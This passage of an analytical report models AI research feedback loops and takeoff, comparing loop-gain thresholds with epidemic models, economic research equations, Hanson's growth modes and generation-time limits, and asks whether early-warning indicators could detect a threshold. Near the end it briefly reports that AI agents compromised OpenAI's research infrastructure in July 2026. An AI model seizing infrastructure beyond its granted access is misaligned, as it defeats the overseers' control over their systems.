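Burtsev simulated the model with four values of the recursive gain. Capability, x, starts at 0 and has a ceiling of 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, sits at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on the same tasks, sits at 0.8. Hardening is 2/(1 − x), so it rises without limit near the ceiling. Closure starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as capability grows, and the delay is half a year. At the baseline speed, AGI would take 24 years without feedback.

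The crossing times in the table are Burtsev's. The two columns for R are derived here from the model's formulas.

| Recursive gain | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
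| 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

With a gain of 0.5, research never comes near the threshold, but feedback still brings ASI forward by about 22 years. Progress can therefore speed up considerably without a self-sustaining takeoff.

With gains of 6 and 15, research is above the threshold from the first day, so there is no approach to the threshold during which the indicators could rise. Only the scenario with a gain of 3 crosses from below, with R passing 1 when capability reaches about 0.11 and falling back below 1 at about 0.30, well before AGI. The crossing itself hardly matters, because even at the highest value of R, a small lead would take more than a century to double (calculated here, from vσ ≈ 0.1 per year). AGI arrives eleven years early mainly because feedback accumulates on both sides of the threshold.

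In this model, critical slowing down could precede the threshold in only one scenario, and in that scenario nobody would notice the threshold. A fast takeoff would need R to keep rising well beyond 1. Burtsev's formulas allow this if closure increases quickly while hardening stays low, but that doesn't happen in any of the four scenarios.

Burtsev notes that a major scientific advance could also raise the ceiling, which would lift R immediately. In the scenario with a gain of 3, R has fallen to 0.88 when capability reaches 0.4. If a new paradigm then doubled the ceiling without changing closure, R would jump to about 2.4 (calculated here). A smooth model of the loop can therefore still produce the sudden jump that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible.

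These numbers are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour and writes that no direct estimates exist for the gain, the shape of the hardening or the speed at which closure rises. The baseline of 24 years comes from expert surveys with median AGI dates of 2047 and 2050. Those surveys predate the steep rise in AI's share of research at Anthropic that began in 2026, so the baseline may be much too long. A shorter baseline would speed up every scenario without changing any value of R in the table.

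### When the threshold belongs to a network

Labs publish papers, hire each other's staff and use the same software, so an improvement in one lab helps others. Burtsev extends the model with a table of numbers that measure, for each pair of labs, how strongly an improvement in one feeds later research in the other. The loop gain of the whole network is the largest eigenvalue of this table, the factor by which improvements eventually multiply on each trip round the network.

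The network can be above the threshold even when no single lab is. Suppose two identical labs each have a loop gain of 0.5 on their own, and each improvement at one lab also leads to 0.55 of an improvement at the other. One improvement then leads to 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 improvements in the next round, so each round's total is larger than the last.

Burtsev simulated three such networks:

- In the closed network, the leading lab has a loop gain of exactly 1 and little passes between labs. It reaches AGI after 10.4 years and ASI 6.1 years later.
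- In the open network, every lab is below 1 but improvements spread easily. AGI comes after 9.8 years and ASI only 2.8 years later, even though research effort is 20% lower.
- In the network of competing blocs, effort is 20% higher but improvements take a year to return. The network's loop gain is about 1.15, AGI arrives after 9.0 years, and ASI follows 4.4 years later.

Suppose, again with illustrative parameters, that the two identical labs each pass on 0.45 instead of 0.55, so that the network is just below the threshold at 0.95. Without delays, if both labs get ahead of their usual path together, that shared lead dies out at only 5% of the rate it would have without feedback. If one lab gets ahead of the other, the gap closes at 95% of that rate (calculated here). The gap between leading labs is easy to observe, but looking for critical slowing down in it would not reveal that the threshold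 was near.

Epidemiologists have the same problem in choosing what to measure. O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, found that for many vaccine-preventable diseases, the autocorrelation of the number of infected people almost always indicates how close the threshold is. The autocorrelation of the number of susceptible people does not, because births and deaths change that number slowly however well the disease spreads. The stock of data centres may be the AI counterpart of the susceptible population. Data centres take years to plan and build, so the stock changes slowly and its autocorrelation would be high at any loop gain.

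Unequal links between labs can also raise a false alarm. *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (Looker, Rock and Dyson, 2026) shows that variance and return time can rise in an epidemic model without a loss of stability. The cause is the one-way influence that Troude and colleagues identified. A few frontier labs whose models everyone else uses could have this kind of influence.

### Imported improvements and chains that die out

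In AI research, the equivalent of an imported case would be an improvement from outside the loop, such as a human researcher's idea, a faster chip or a technique from another field. The chain would be the later improvements that AI finds because the first one made it a better researcher. Outside improvements are plentiful, so they could provide the steady background that the indicators need. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply a loop gain of about 0.6, at which each outside improvement would lead to about 2.5 improvements in total, including itself.

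The comparison with an epidemic is weaker when it comes to dying out, because infected people recover but a better algorithm stays better. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models improvements that arrive one at a time at random moments, each raising capability permanently. When the ratio r, which plays the same role as loop gain, is below 1, each improvement makes the average wait for the next one longer. At r = 1 the average wait stays the same, and above 1 it gets shorter.

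A lead can still fade in this model. When r is below 1, a field that makes an early discovery takes longer to make its next one, so its expected lead over an otherwise identical field shrinks on a logarithmic scale. At r = 1, the expected lead stays constant. This agrees with Burtsev's equation, although Li and colleagues do not examine critical slowing down.

The level of AI capability is therefore the wrong series for the epidemic formulas. Capability resembles the total number of people ever infected, which never falls and is strongly autocorrelated at every value of R. The number of people infected now is closer to the current flow of improvements that earlier improvements made possible. Nobody measures that flow directly, and it is hard to separate from the flow of outside improvements.

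Innovation may also lack the kind of threshold that epidemics have. In the model from *The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (Sood, Mathieu and colleagues, 2010), each new invention pairs with every existing one, and each pair produces p further inventions on average. When N inventions already exist, a new one therefore leads to an average of pN others. As the stock grows, pN can rise past 1 without any change in outside conditions.

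If inventions never become obsolete, this process has some chance of explosive growth for every p above zero, so there is no threshold above zero. Growth is slow for a long time, then faster than exponential. If inventions become obsolete quickly enough, surviving populations can linger in a slow state until random fluctuations carry them past an unstable one. As obsolescence slows, the two states move together, merge and vanish, as in a fold bifurcation.

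This is a serious objection to treating improvements as separate chains, since new AI methods often combine old ones. But the model of Sood and colleagues leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so the productivity of each pair never falls, however many inventions there are. In Burtsev's model, hardening works against the feedback and makes a small lead shrink when R is below 1. The case for a transcritical threshold in AI research therefore depends on ideas becoming harder to find fast enough to offset the benefit of having more of them to combine.

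The epidemic model also assumes that imported cases arrive at a steady rate, h, whereas the inputs to AI research have grown quickly. Doubling h doubles both the mean and the variance but leaves the autocorrelation the same, so hiring more researchers or buying more chips could raise the variance without changing the loop gain.

Takeoff most resembles a transcritical bifurcation before the threshold, where the recovery rate falls in proportion to 1 − R in both cases. Beyond the threshold, an epidemic has a new equilibrium close to the old one, because the disease runs short of people to infect. Burtsev's model has no such nearby equilibrium. Once R passes 1, a lead keeps growing until hardening catches up, and how far AI gets depends on how much room for progress remains.

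## The view that takeoff is a growth threshold crossed without slowing down

Unlike infection models, economic models of takeoff assume that AI progress is always under way. Their equilibrium is therefore a rate of growth, and help from AI raises that rate. As the loop gain approaches 1, a disturbance need not take longer to die out.

### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Versions of it underlie most economic models of AI takeoff:

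dA/dt = d·L^q·A^(1−b).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. L is research effort and d is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent q measures the returns to effort and is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

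Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = d·L^q·A^(−b). If b is 1 and effort stays fixed, the growth rate halves every time A doubles. A steady growth rate therefore requires ever more effort. If effort grows at rate n, g settles at qn/b.

Ord explains how later models turn this equation into a feedback loop. Once AI can do research as well as people can, research labour (L) equals the compute devoted to it (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the software (A), or L = C·A. A then enters the equation twice, with a total exponent of 1 + q − b. If that total exceeds 1, growth accelerates even if compute stays fixed.

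AI does only part of the research today. Let f be AI's share of research effort, in the sense that 1% more AI labour adds f% to the total. The exponent becomes 1 + qf − b, and the loop gain is

R = qf/b.

This is Burtsev's ratio in other letters, with qf as the feedback that survives and b as the hardening.

Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this model, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. Its alternative model separates efficiency (the research output AI gets from each unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all). In this report's terms, progress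 then raises f as well as A. Each improvement adds to research effort in two ways, so the loop could become self-sustaining at a smaller f than b/q.

### Equivalent ways to state the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues instead use the total elasticity. This is the percentage by which the pace of discovery, dA/dt, rises when A rises by 1%, counting every route by which A affects discovery. In the notation above, it equals 1 − b + qf, or 1 − b(1 − R), so it passes 1 exactly when R does, whatever the value of b.

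Loop gain and total elasticity can be far apart away from the threshold. A loop gain of 0.5 corresponds to a total elasticity of 0.75 if b is 0.5, and of zero if b is 2. Loop gain is easier to interpret when judging how near the threshold is, because it is the fraction of the drag from ideas getting harder to find that AI offsets.

Nobody observes q and b directly, but past growth rates give their ratio. Before AI contributed much, growth settled at qn/b, so q/b is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that AI software has probably improved faster than the effort behind it has grown, which implies a loop gain above 1 under full automation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes q/b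 equal to 1, so full automation would bring the loop gain exactly to the threshold.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use the same ratio in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, where progress accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. They cite a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a loop that fizzles and one that explodes.

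Past growth rates may also be a poor guide to the effects of a sudden increase in effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges inferences from them on the ground that only so much research can run in parallel. When a field's workforce grows tenfold over decades, researchers can build each result on the last, but if the same growth happened at once, they would have to work side by side. In the equation, q would therefore be smaller for sudden growth than for gradual growth.

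Even a genuine crossing may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the software quickly until another part becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a system runs two algorithms, one after the other, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that algorithm needs almost no compute, improving it further hardly matters, so f falls and R drops back below 1. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

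### How much automation the threshold requires

When q equals b, the single research loop needs full automation to reach R = 1, but a wider set of loops needs much less automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which better software helps research on chips, better chips help research on software, and higher output pays for more of both. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

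*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same work, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to bring on explosive growth. The calculation needs only labour's share of the economy, the degree of diminishing returns in each kind of research, and the share of tasks automated. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

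Growth rises much faster near the threshold than before it. They estimate that automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive. An observer who saw growth double might take this for a useful but modest gain, even though the economy would already be more than 60% of the way to the threshold.

The low figure of 13% depends on an assumption that Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Their model combines tasks so that work only humans can do never becomes a bottleneck. If it did, each additional AI worker would add less, and the growth due to AI would trail off. They show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this effect, but nobody knows how fast companies will automate the remaining tasks.

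Growth after crossing the threshold can also be slow or fast. Davidson and colleagues note that a system just past the threshold may take decades to reach a singularity, the date at which the equations give infinite growth. But in an illustrative simulation without bottlenecks, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite. The model must stop describing reality by the date of the singularity at the latest.

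### The growth rate as the threshold approaches

The research equation also determines how growth recovers from a disturbance. The derivation that follows is worked out here. It starts from a formula that Cunningham and colleagues publish for the change in the growth rate, which in the present notation is

d(ln g)/dt = q·(growth rate of effort) − b·g.

Effort grows for two reasons: companies add staff and compute from outside, and AI's own share of the work becomes more productive at rate f·g. Write m for the outside contribution after multiplying by q. Then

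d(ln g)/dt = m − b(1 − R)·g.

Outside inputs push growth up, and the part of the drag that AI does not offset pulls it down. Since the rate of change of 1/g is −(1/g) times the rate of change of ln g,

d(1/g)/dt = b(1 − R) − m/g.

The inverse growth rate therefore approaches b(1 − R)/m, closing any gap at rate m. The doubling time of A is 0.69 times the inverse growth rate, so it behaves the same way. As R rises to 1, the value that the doubling time approaches falls linearly to zero, but the recovery rate stays at m because it does not depend on R.

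Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute each triple every year, a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. The table uses m = 1.1 per year and b = 1. Its last column is for shocks that make growth fluctuate by 10% of its settled value, a size chosen for illustration.

| Loop gain R | Settled growth rate (per year) | Settled doubling time (years) | Recovery rate (per year) | Quarterly autocorrelation of log growth | Standard deviation of growth rate (per year) |
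|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.76 | 1.1 |

The reason is that as R rises, each unit of progress meets less drag, but progress speeds up until the total drag again balances the push from outside. That total returns growth to its settled rate after a disturbance, and it always equals m. On a logarithmic scale, raising R moves the bowl of the earlier picture towards faster growth without changing its shape. Steady shocks to research productivity then give the logarithm of the growth rate a variance of s²/(2m) and an autocorrelation over a time t of exp(−mt) at every R below 1, so neither indicator gives any warning as R approaches 1.

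This agrees with Burtsev's result that a lead dies out at rate vσ(1 − R), where v is the growth rate g and σ is b. If g has settled at m/(b(1 − R)), that rate equals m. Burtsev's recovery rate falls if R rises while v stays the same, but it stays constant if v has time to rise with R. If R rises too quickly for v to adjust fully, the recovery rate lies between those two cases.

Multiplied out, the equation is dg/dt = m·g − b(1 − R)·g², which is the transcritical normal form from the beginning of this discussion, with growth rate in place of the number of infected people. Its bifurcation is at m = 0, where outside inputs stop growing, and not at R = 1. At R = 1 the equilibrium moves off to infinity without losing stability.

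### What an observer would see

The warning in this view is a shrinking doubling time. Suppose R rose steadily from 0.5 to 1 over two years and kept rising at the same pace, with m and b as above. Growth would lag somewhat behind its moving target, since the recovery time is about eleven months. The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency would go through these values (calculated here, ignoring the extra boost to effort that comes directly from automating more tasks):

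| Years elapsed | Loop gain R | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 108 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 92 |
| 1.5 | 0.875 | 71 |
| 2 | 1 | 46 |
| 2.5 | 1.125 | 20 |

The threshold is not visible in the series. The equation reaches its singularity about ten months after R passes 1, but a real research loop would have hit some limit on its speed long before then. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. The doubling time can shrink without limit if each trip brings a bigger improvement, but growth can become infinite only if the trips take less and less time.

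At exactly R = 1, the growth rate rises exponentially at rate m and A grows as a double exponential, so the equation has no singularity even without such limits. This is one example of growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, a class that Ord says economic models tend to overlook.

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post from a writing programme run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes shortening doubling times inside AI labs as the most immediate evidence that software research feeds on itself. The post adds that growth in experimental compute could also shorten them. This is consistent with the equation, where the settled doubling time depends on (1 − R)/m. Doubling m, the growth of outside inputs, therefore has the same effect as raising the loop gain R from 0 to 0.5.

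In principle, the fluctuations could distinguish these two causes. If outside inputs grew twice as fast, deviations in log growth would die out twice as fast and their variance would halve, whereas a rise in the loop gain would change neither. But five years of data would contain only about five recovery times, too few for a reliable test.

As a cleaner test, the post proposes checking whether progress keeps accelerating once the supply of chips nears its limits. When m is zero, the equation becomes d(1/g)/dt = b(1 − R), whose sign shows which side of the threshold research is on. Starting from 0.32 years, the doubling time would rise to about 0.66 years within a year if R = 0.5, and fall to about 0.18 years if R = 1.2.

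### Two ways to misread the indicators

A slowdown in outside inputs could set off a false alarm about takeoff. If staff and compute grew at a quarter of their present rate, m would drop from 1.1 to about 0.28, the variance of log growth would quadruple, and its quarterly autocorrelation would rise from 0.76 to 0.93. These are the standard signs of an approaching transition, but progress would be slowing and takeoff would be no nearer. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a slowdown plausible because power, capital or the growth of the wider economy could limit how fast compute expands.

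Measuring growth in percentage points per year creates another false signal, because a 10% fluctuation in the growth rate is larger in absolute terms when growth is faster. Between R = 0 and R = 0.9 in the table above, the variance of the raw growth rate rises a hundredfold, although the system recovers from disturbances exactly as fast as before. An analyst might mistake this rise in variance for critical slowing down. Taking the logarithm of the growth rate removes the rise.

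Taking logarithms also removes most of the rise in the epidemic model's variance, so only autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases. It rises towards 1 before an outbreak in the epidemic model but stays constant in the research equation.

Analysing the level of capability instead of its growth rate makes matters worse, because the level is strongly autocorrelated at any loop gain. For a straight line with n points, the usual formula gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of exactly 1 − 3/n. That is 0.88 for two years of monthly data and 0.95 for five years, although the line contains no randomness and nothing about it is slowing down. The autocorrelation would therefore rise as more data was collected, which would look like a warning.

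Variance is just as unreliable. Over a window of one year, a straight line with slope g on a logarithmic scale has a variance of g²/12, so doubling the growth rate quadruples the variance. Subtracting the trend first solves the problem only if the trend has the right shape. A straight line fitted to accelerating progress leaves residuals that curve slowly from positive to negative and back, so successive residuals are very similar.

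### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can also speed up without a feedback threshold, if a small part of the economy has been growing faster than the rest all along. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to estimates of world output over two million years. He described the record with three modes of growth, in which output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, about every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the mode before.

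Hanson argues that a new growth mode exists in small quantities well before it affects the total. Farming populations grew for several millennia before farming dominated. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

In Hanson's additive version of the model, total output is the sum of the old and new sectors, with hunting doubling every 230,000 years and farming every 860. At those rates, farming would double the growth rate of total output once it made up only 0.4% of the economy. Its share would take about 5,700 years to rise from 1% to half (calculated here).

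In this account, the old mode was already unstable when the first farmers appeared, rather than a stable state that gradually weakened. If a famine had halved the farming share early on, the share would have started growing again from the lower level, delaying the transition by about 860 years. Nothing would have pulled it back to its earlier path, so there is no recovery to slow down. The useful warning is in the composition of output, where the new sector is already growing at the rate the whole economy will later reach.

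Hanson's model allows some transitions to be sharper than others, through a parameter for how readily one growth mode replaces another. The fit suggests that farming displaced hunting sharply because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, which made the industrial transition much smoother. The comparison suggests that AI would change research gradually if it mainly made human researchers more productive, and abruptly if it mainly replaced them.

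Hanson acknowledges that forecasting by watching small sectors has a weakness, which is that fast-growing activities are common and almost all of them slow down once they become large relative to the economy. Journals look like a leading indicator partly because historians know what followed. AI's growing share of research at Anthropic is the kind of trend to watch on Hanson's account, but ordinary tools also gain share rapidly as they spread through a company.

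The historical evidence does not settle whether growth came in separate modes or as one continuous acceleration. Four exponentials fitted Hanson's data better than a single curve of ever-accelerating growth, with an average error of 1.8% against 10%, but they had more adjustable parameters. The single curve also predicted infinite output in 2004. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been dramatically faster than before and leaves open which explanation is right. If Hanson's pattern continued, the 1998 model would put the doubling time of world output in the next mode at about two weeks. That figure extrapolates from two or three transitions and assumes that the next would resemble them.

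## Does the research loop recover more slowly near the threshold, and is there time to see it?

Burtsev's model and the economists' research equation both put the threshold at a loop gain of R = 1. In Burtsev's model, a small lead takes longer to fade as R approaches 1, while in the research equation a disturbance fades at the same rate however close R is to 1. The difference comes from their assumptions about how fast research is moving and how long an improvement takes to lead to better research.

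### One equation, three cases

Burtsev's delay equation covers both models. With b for the rate at which ideas get harder to find and T for the generation time, a small lead y changes according to

dy/dt = −vb·y(t) + vbR·y(t − T),

where v is the speed of progress. If the lead fades as exp(−kt), the recovery rate k satisfies

k = vb − vbR·exp(kT).

When staff and compute grow steadily, v settles at m/(b(1 − R)), where m is the push from those outside inputs. The delay doesn't change this speed, because once v has settled, growth is the same as it was one generation earlier.

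- **Immediate feedback.** Inputs grow, v has settled and T is zero. Then k = vb(1 − R) = m at every loop gain below 1.
- **Fixed speed.** T is zero, but v stays the same while R rises. Then k = vb(1 − R), which falls to zero in a straight line.
- **Delayed feedback.** Inputs grow, v has settled, and each improvement takes a fixed time T to return. For small k, exp(kT) is about 1 + kT, which gives k ≈ m(1 − R)/(1 − R + mRT). Close to the threshold this becomes (1 − R)/(RT), and k again falls to zero.

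The table gives values calculated here for m = 1.1 per year and T = 0.5 years. The fixed-speed column uses the speed that research would have without feedback.

| Loop gain R | Recovery rate, immediate feedback (per year) | Recovery rate, fixed speed (per year) | Recovery rate, delayed feedback (per year) | Recovery time, delayed feedback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
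| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.055 | 0.094 | 10.6 |

With immediate feedback, research speeds up by exactly enough to make up for the weaker drag. A delay breaks this balance, because an improvement takes at least one generation to feed back into research, however fast research is moving. If the improvement returns at 90% of its previous size every half-year, it takes nearly five years to shrink to about a third of its original size.

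The delayed case is closest to how AI companies work, since designing, training and deploying a model takes months. The fixed-speed case would apply if something outside the loop held the pace steady. For instance, a company might keep to a limit on monthly progress by slowing the growth of its staff and compute as AI took over more of the work.

### A slow recovery that is easy to miss

So critical slowing down does return once feedback takes time. Whether the early-warning indicators would pick it up is less clear.

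Suppose R is 0.9, speed has settled and a lucky discovery puts research slightly ahead. About 40% of the lead remains after one month and 1% after five, so an observer might conclude that research had recovered. But the better AI from the discovery reaches the research process after half a year. The lead then climbs back to about 33% of its original size in the seventh month, and a third wave peaks at about 22% roughly half a year later. Each wave is lower and wider than the one before. The slowly fading component that sets the 5.6-year recovery time starts at only 16% of the original disturbance.

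The next table shows how this affects the indicators if steady shocks of size s hit research productivity. The figures are calculated here from the exact solution of the delay equation for the logarithm of the growth rate.

| Loop gain R | Variance | Autocorrelation, measurements a quarter apart | Autocorrelation, measurements a year apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45s² | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.32s² | 0.71 | 0.43 |
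| 0.8 | 0.18s² | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.12s² | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Variance and quarterly autocorrelation both fall as the threshold approaches, which is the opposite of the standard warning sign. Only the yearly autocorrelation rises, and it barely changes between R = 0.8 and R = 0.9.

These figures assume that the speed of research has fully adjusted to the stronger loop. At R = 0.9, research would settle at a speed that increases algorithmic efficiency about 60,000-fold a year, and it would take years to reach that speed even without other obstacles. If R rose to 0.9 while the speed stayed where it would settle at R = 0.6, roughly today's estimated loop gain, the recovery time would be about eight years. The variance would triple, and the quarterly autocorrelation would rise from 0.69 to 0.90.

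The familiar warning therefore appears only if loop gain rises faster than research can speed up. But fluctuations also need several recovery times to grow to their new size, and in that case they wouldn't have enough time.

### Generation time and growth above the threshold

The same delay determines what happens after the threshold. In the research equation with immediate feedback, growth heads toward a singularity. Ord argues that the singularity arises mostly because the equation treats improvement as continuous.

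In reality, AI improves in steps. One system helps to build the next, and the gain arrives when the next one is ready. If A is capability and each trip round the loop adds an amount f(A), then

next A = A + f(A).

Capability starts at a finite level and each trip around the research loop adds a finite amount, so it is still finite after any finite number of trips. If every trip takes the same time, or if trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so capability can't become infinite by any date.

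A small example worked out for this report shows how much the steps matter. Let f(A) = A², start at A = 1, and let each trip take half a year. The continuous version of the equation reaches infinity after one trip. The stepwise version gives 2 after one trip, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five trips, or two and a half years. It grows extremely fast but stays finite after any number of trips.

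Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves that growth has a singularity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite time. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, so they qualify. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite total, so they don't.
- **The boundlessness condition.** Capability must eventually pass every finite level. Each trip may add less than the last, provided the total has no ceiling.

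Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives the example of a loop that multiplies capability by 2^A on every trip but has no singularity, because its generation time on the nth trip shrinks only as 1/n. Another loop adds only 1/n on each trip, but its generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01, which is enough for a singularity.

The idea has a precedent in a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the faster computers then need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after, and so on. The generation time halves with each doubling and shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years and the model's computing speed becomes infinite.

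Ord thinks real generation times are highly unlikely to shrink like this. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but such quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would soon run out. On the path Ord considers plausible, growth starts at human speed, accelerates as automation shortens the generation time, settles into a much faster but steady exponential, and eventually plateaus.

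With a minimum generation time, growth would usually be faster than exponential but have no singularity. Continuous equations can produce such growth only in a narrow range of cases, such as dA/dt = A·log A.

### What this means for the delayed case

The delayed case has a fixed generation time, so it cannot have a singularity at any loop gain. In an example calculated here with m = 1.1 per year, b = 1 and T = 0.5 years, the growth rate has settled at its value for R = 0.5 when R jumps to 1.2. With immediate feedback, growth becomes infinite after about fourteen months. With delayed feedback, the growth rate eventually rises by about 20% every half-year, because each round of improvements is 1.2 times as large as the one before.

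At exactly R = 1, the growth rate in the delayed case eventually rises linearly, by m/T each year. Ord describes growth of this shape, in which a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This pattern never produces a singularity, though an observer might mistake those figures for the start of one.

Whether growth becomes vertical depends on the whole future path of the generation time, so Ord treats evidence that returns are currently above the threshold as only weak evidence of an explosion. He suggests also tracking how quickly and how far the generation time can fall.

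A falling generation time also matters below the threshold, because it speeds up recovery. In the delayed case, a recovery rate of 0.51 per year fits a loop gain (R) of 0.65 with a generation time of half a year, but it fits an R of 0.8 with a generation time of a quarter of a year equally well. If automation halved the generation time while R rose from 0.65 to 0.8, the recovery rate would not change, and an analyst would see no slowing. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, above all for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. The indicators would be nearly impossible to interpret without those figures.

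### How fast the loop gain may be moving

The indicators also need the loop gain to change slowly compared with recovery, and the evidence about its speed is indirect.

AI's use in research is growing quickly. The Decoder, a news site, reports that over one six-month period, OpenAI's share of compute for internal coding inference (running its own models to write code) rose a hundredfold, doubling about every four weeks, and its use of tokens by AI agents rose about 22-fold, doubling about every six weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar doubling time for the value of researchers' use at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

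OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used coding agents only modestly in January 2026 but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. Before June, agents' total running time was below the research staff's total working time. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work.

However, use does not measure loop gain. A share that rises a hundredfold must start at 1% or less, so the rise cannot happen twice. OpenAI acknowledges that neither the compute share nor the token count measures research progress directly, and it expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics because research has many possible bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output in August. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

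Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop itself is getting stronger, but they don't estimate how quickly.

Even a moderate rise in R would be too fast for the indicators. A simple test compares the recovery rate with the proportional rate at which the remaining gap, 1 − R, is closing. Once the gap closes faster than disturbances fade, recovery can no longer keep up. The results below are this report's own calculations for the delayed case with half-year trips.

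If R rises by 0.25 a year, the pace used earlier for the doubling-time calculation, the two rates are equal at R ≈ 0.58, slightly below today's estimate of about 0.6. For recovery to keep up until R = 0.9, R would have to rise by less than 0.018 a year. At 0.018 a year, R would take about 17 years to go from 0.6 to 0.9.

The short record is an equally serious problem. At R = 0.9, ten recovery times would last 56 years, but OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher begins in January 2025.

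OpenAI has already experienced one large disturbance, though it shows only how quickly an input to the research loop recovers. On 20 July 2026 the company temporarily shut down the service it used to train models, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra models further. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but a 17% rise in computing for other models offset about 85% of that fall.

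Compute therefore went to new uses within a week. Any effect on capability would come later and last longer, because the work that teams delayed in July would have helped build tools for later research. Nobody has published a data series showing how long such a gap takes to close.

### Bifurcation delay

If the loop gain is rising quickly, research could also cross the threshold some time before anyone sees the effect. Epidemiologists call this lag "bifurcation delay". *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* (Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the time between a disease becoming able to spread by itself and the first major outbreak.

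They simulated a population in which transmission rises steadily and infections occasionally arrive from outside, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. The delay depends mainly on the rate at which outside infections arrive (the sparking rate) and the rate at which the reproduction number rises (the sweep rate). Raising either one shortens the delay on average. When sparks are rare, the sweep rate matters less, because by the time the first spark arrives, it is almost certain to start an epidemic.

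The simplest version of their analysis uses the earlier rule that a chain dies out with probability 1/R. With R = 1 + wt, where w is the sweep rate and t the time since the crossing, and with sparks arriving at rate a, the chance that no major outbreak has started by time t is

exp(−at + (a/w)·ln(1 + wt)).

The table gives the median delay for three combinations, calculated here from that formula.

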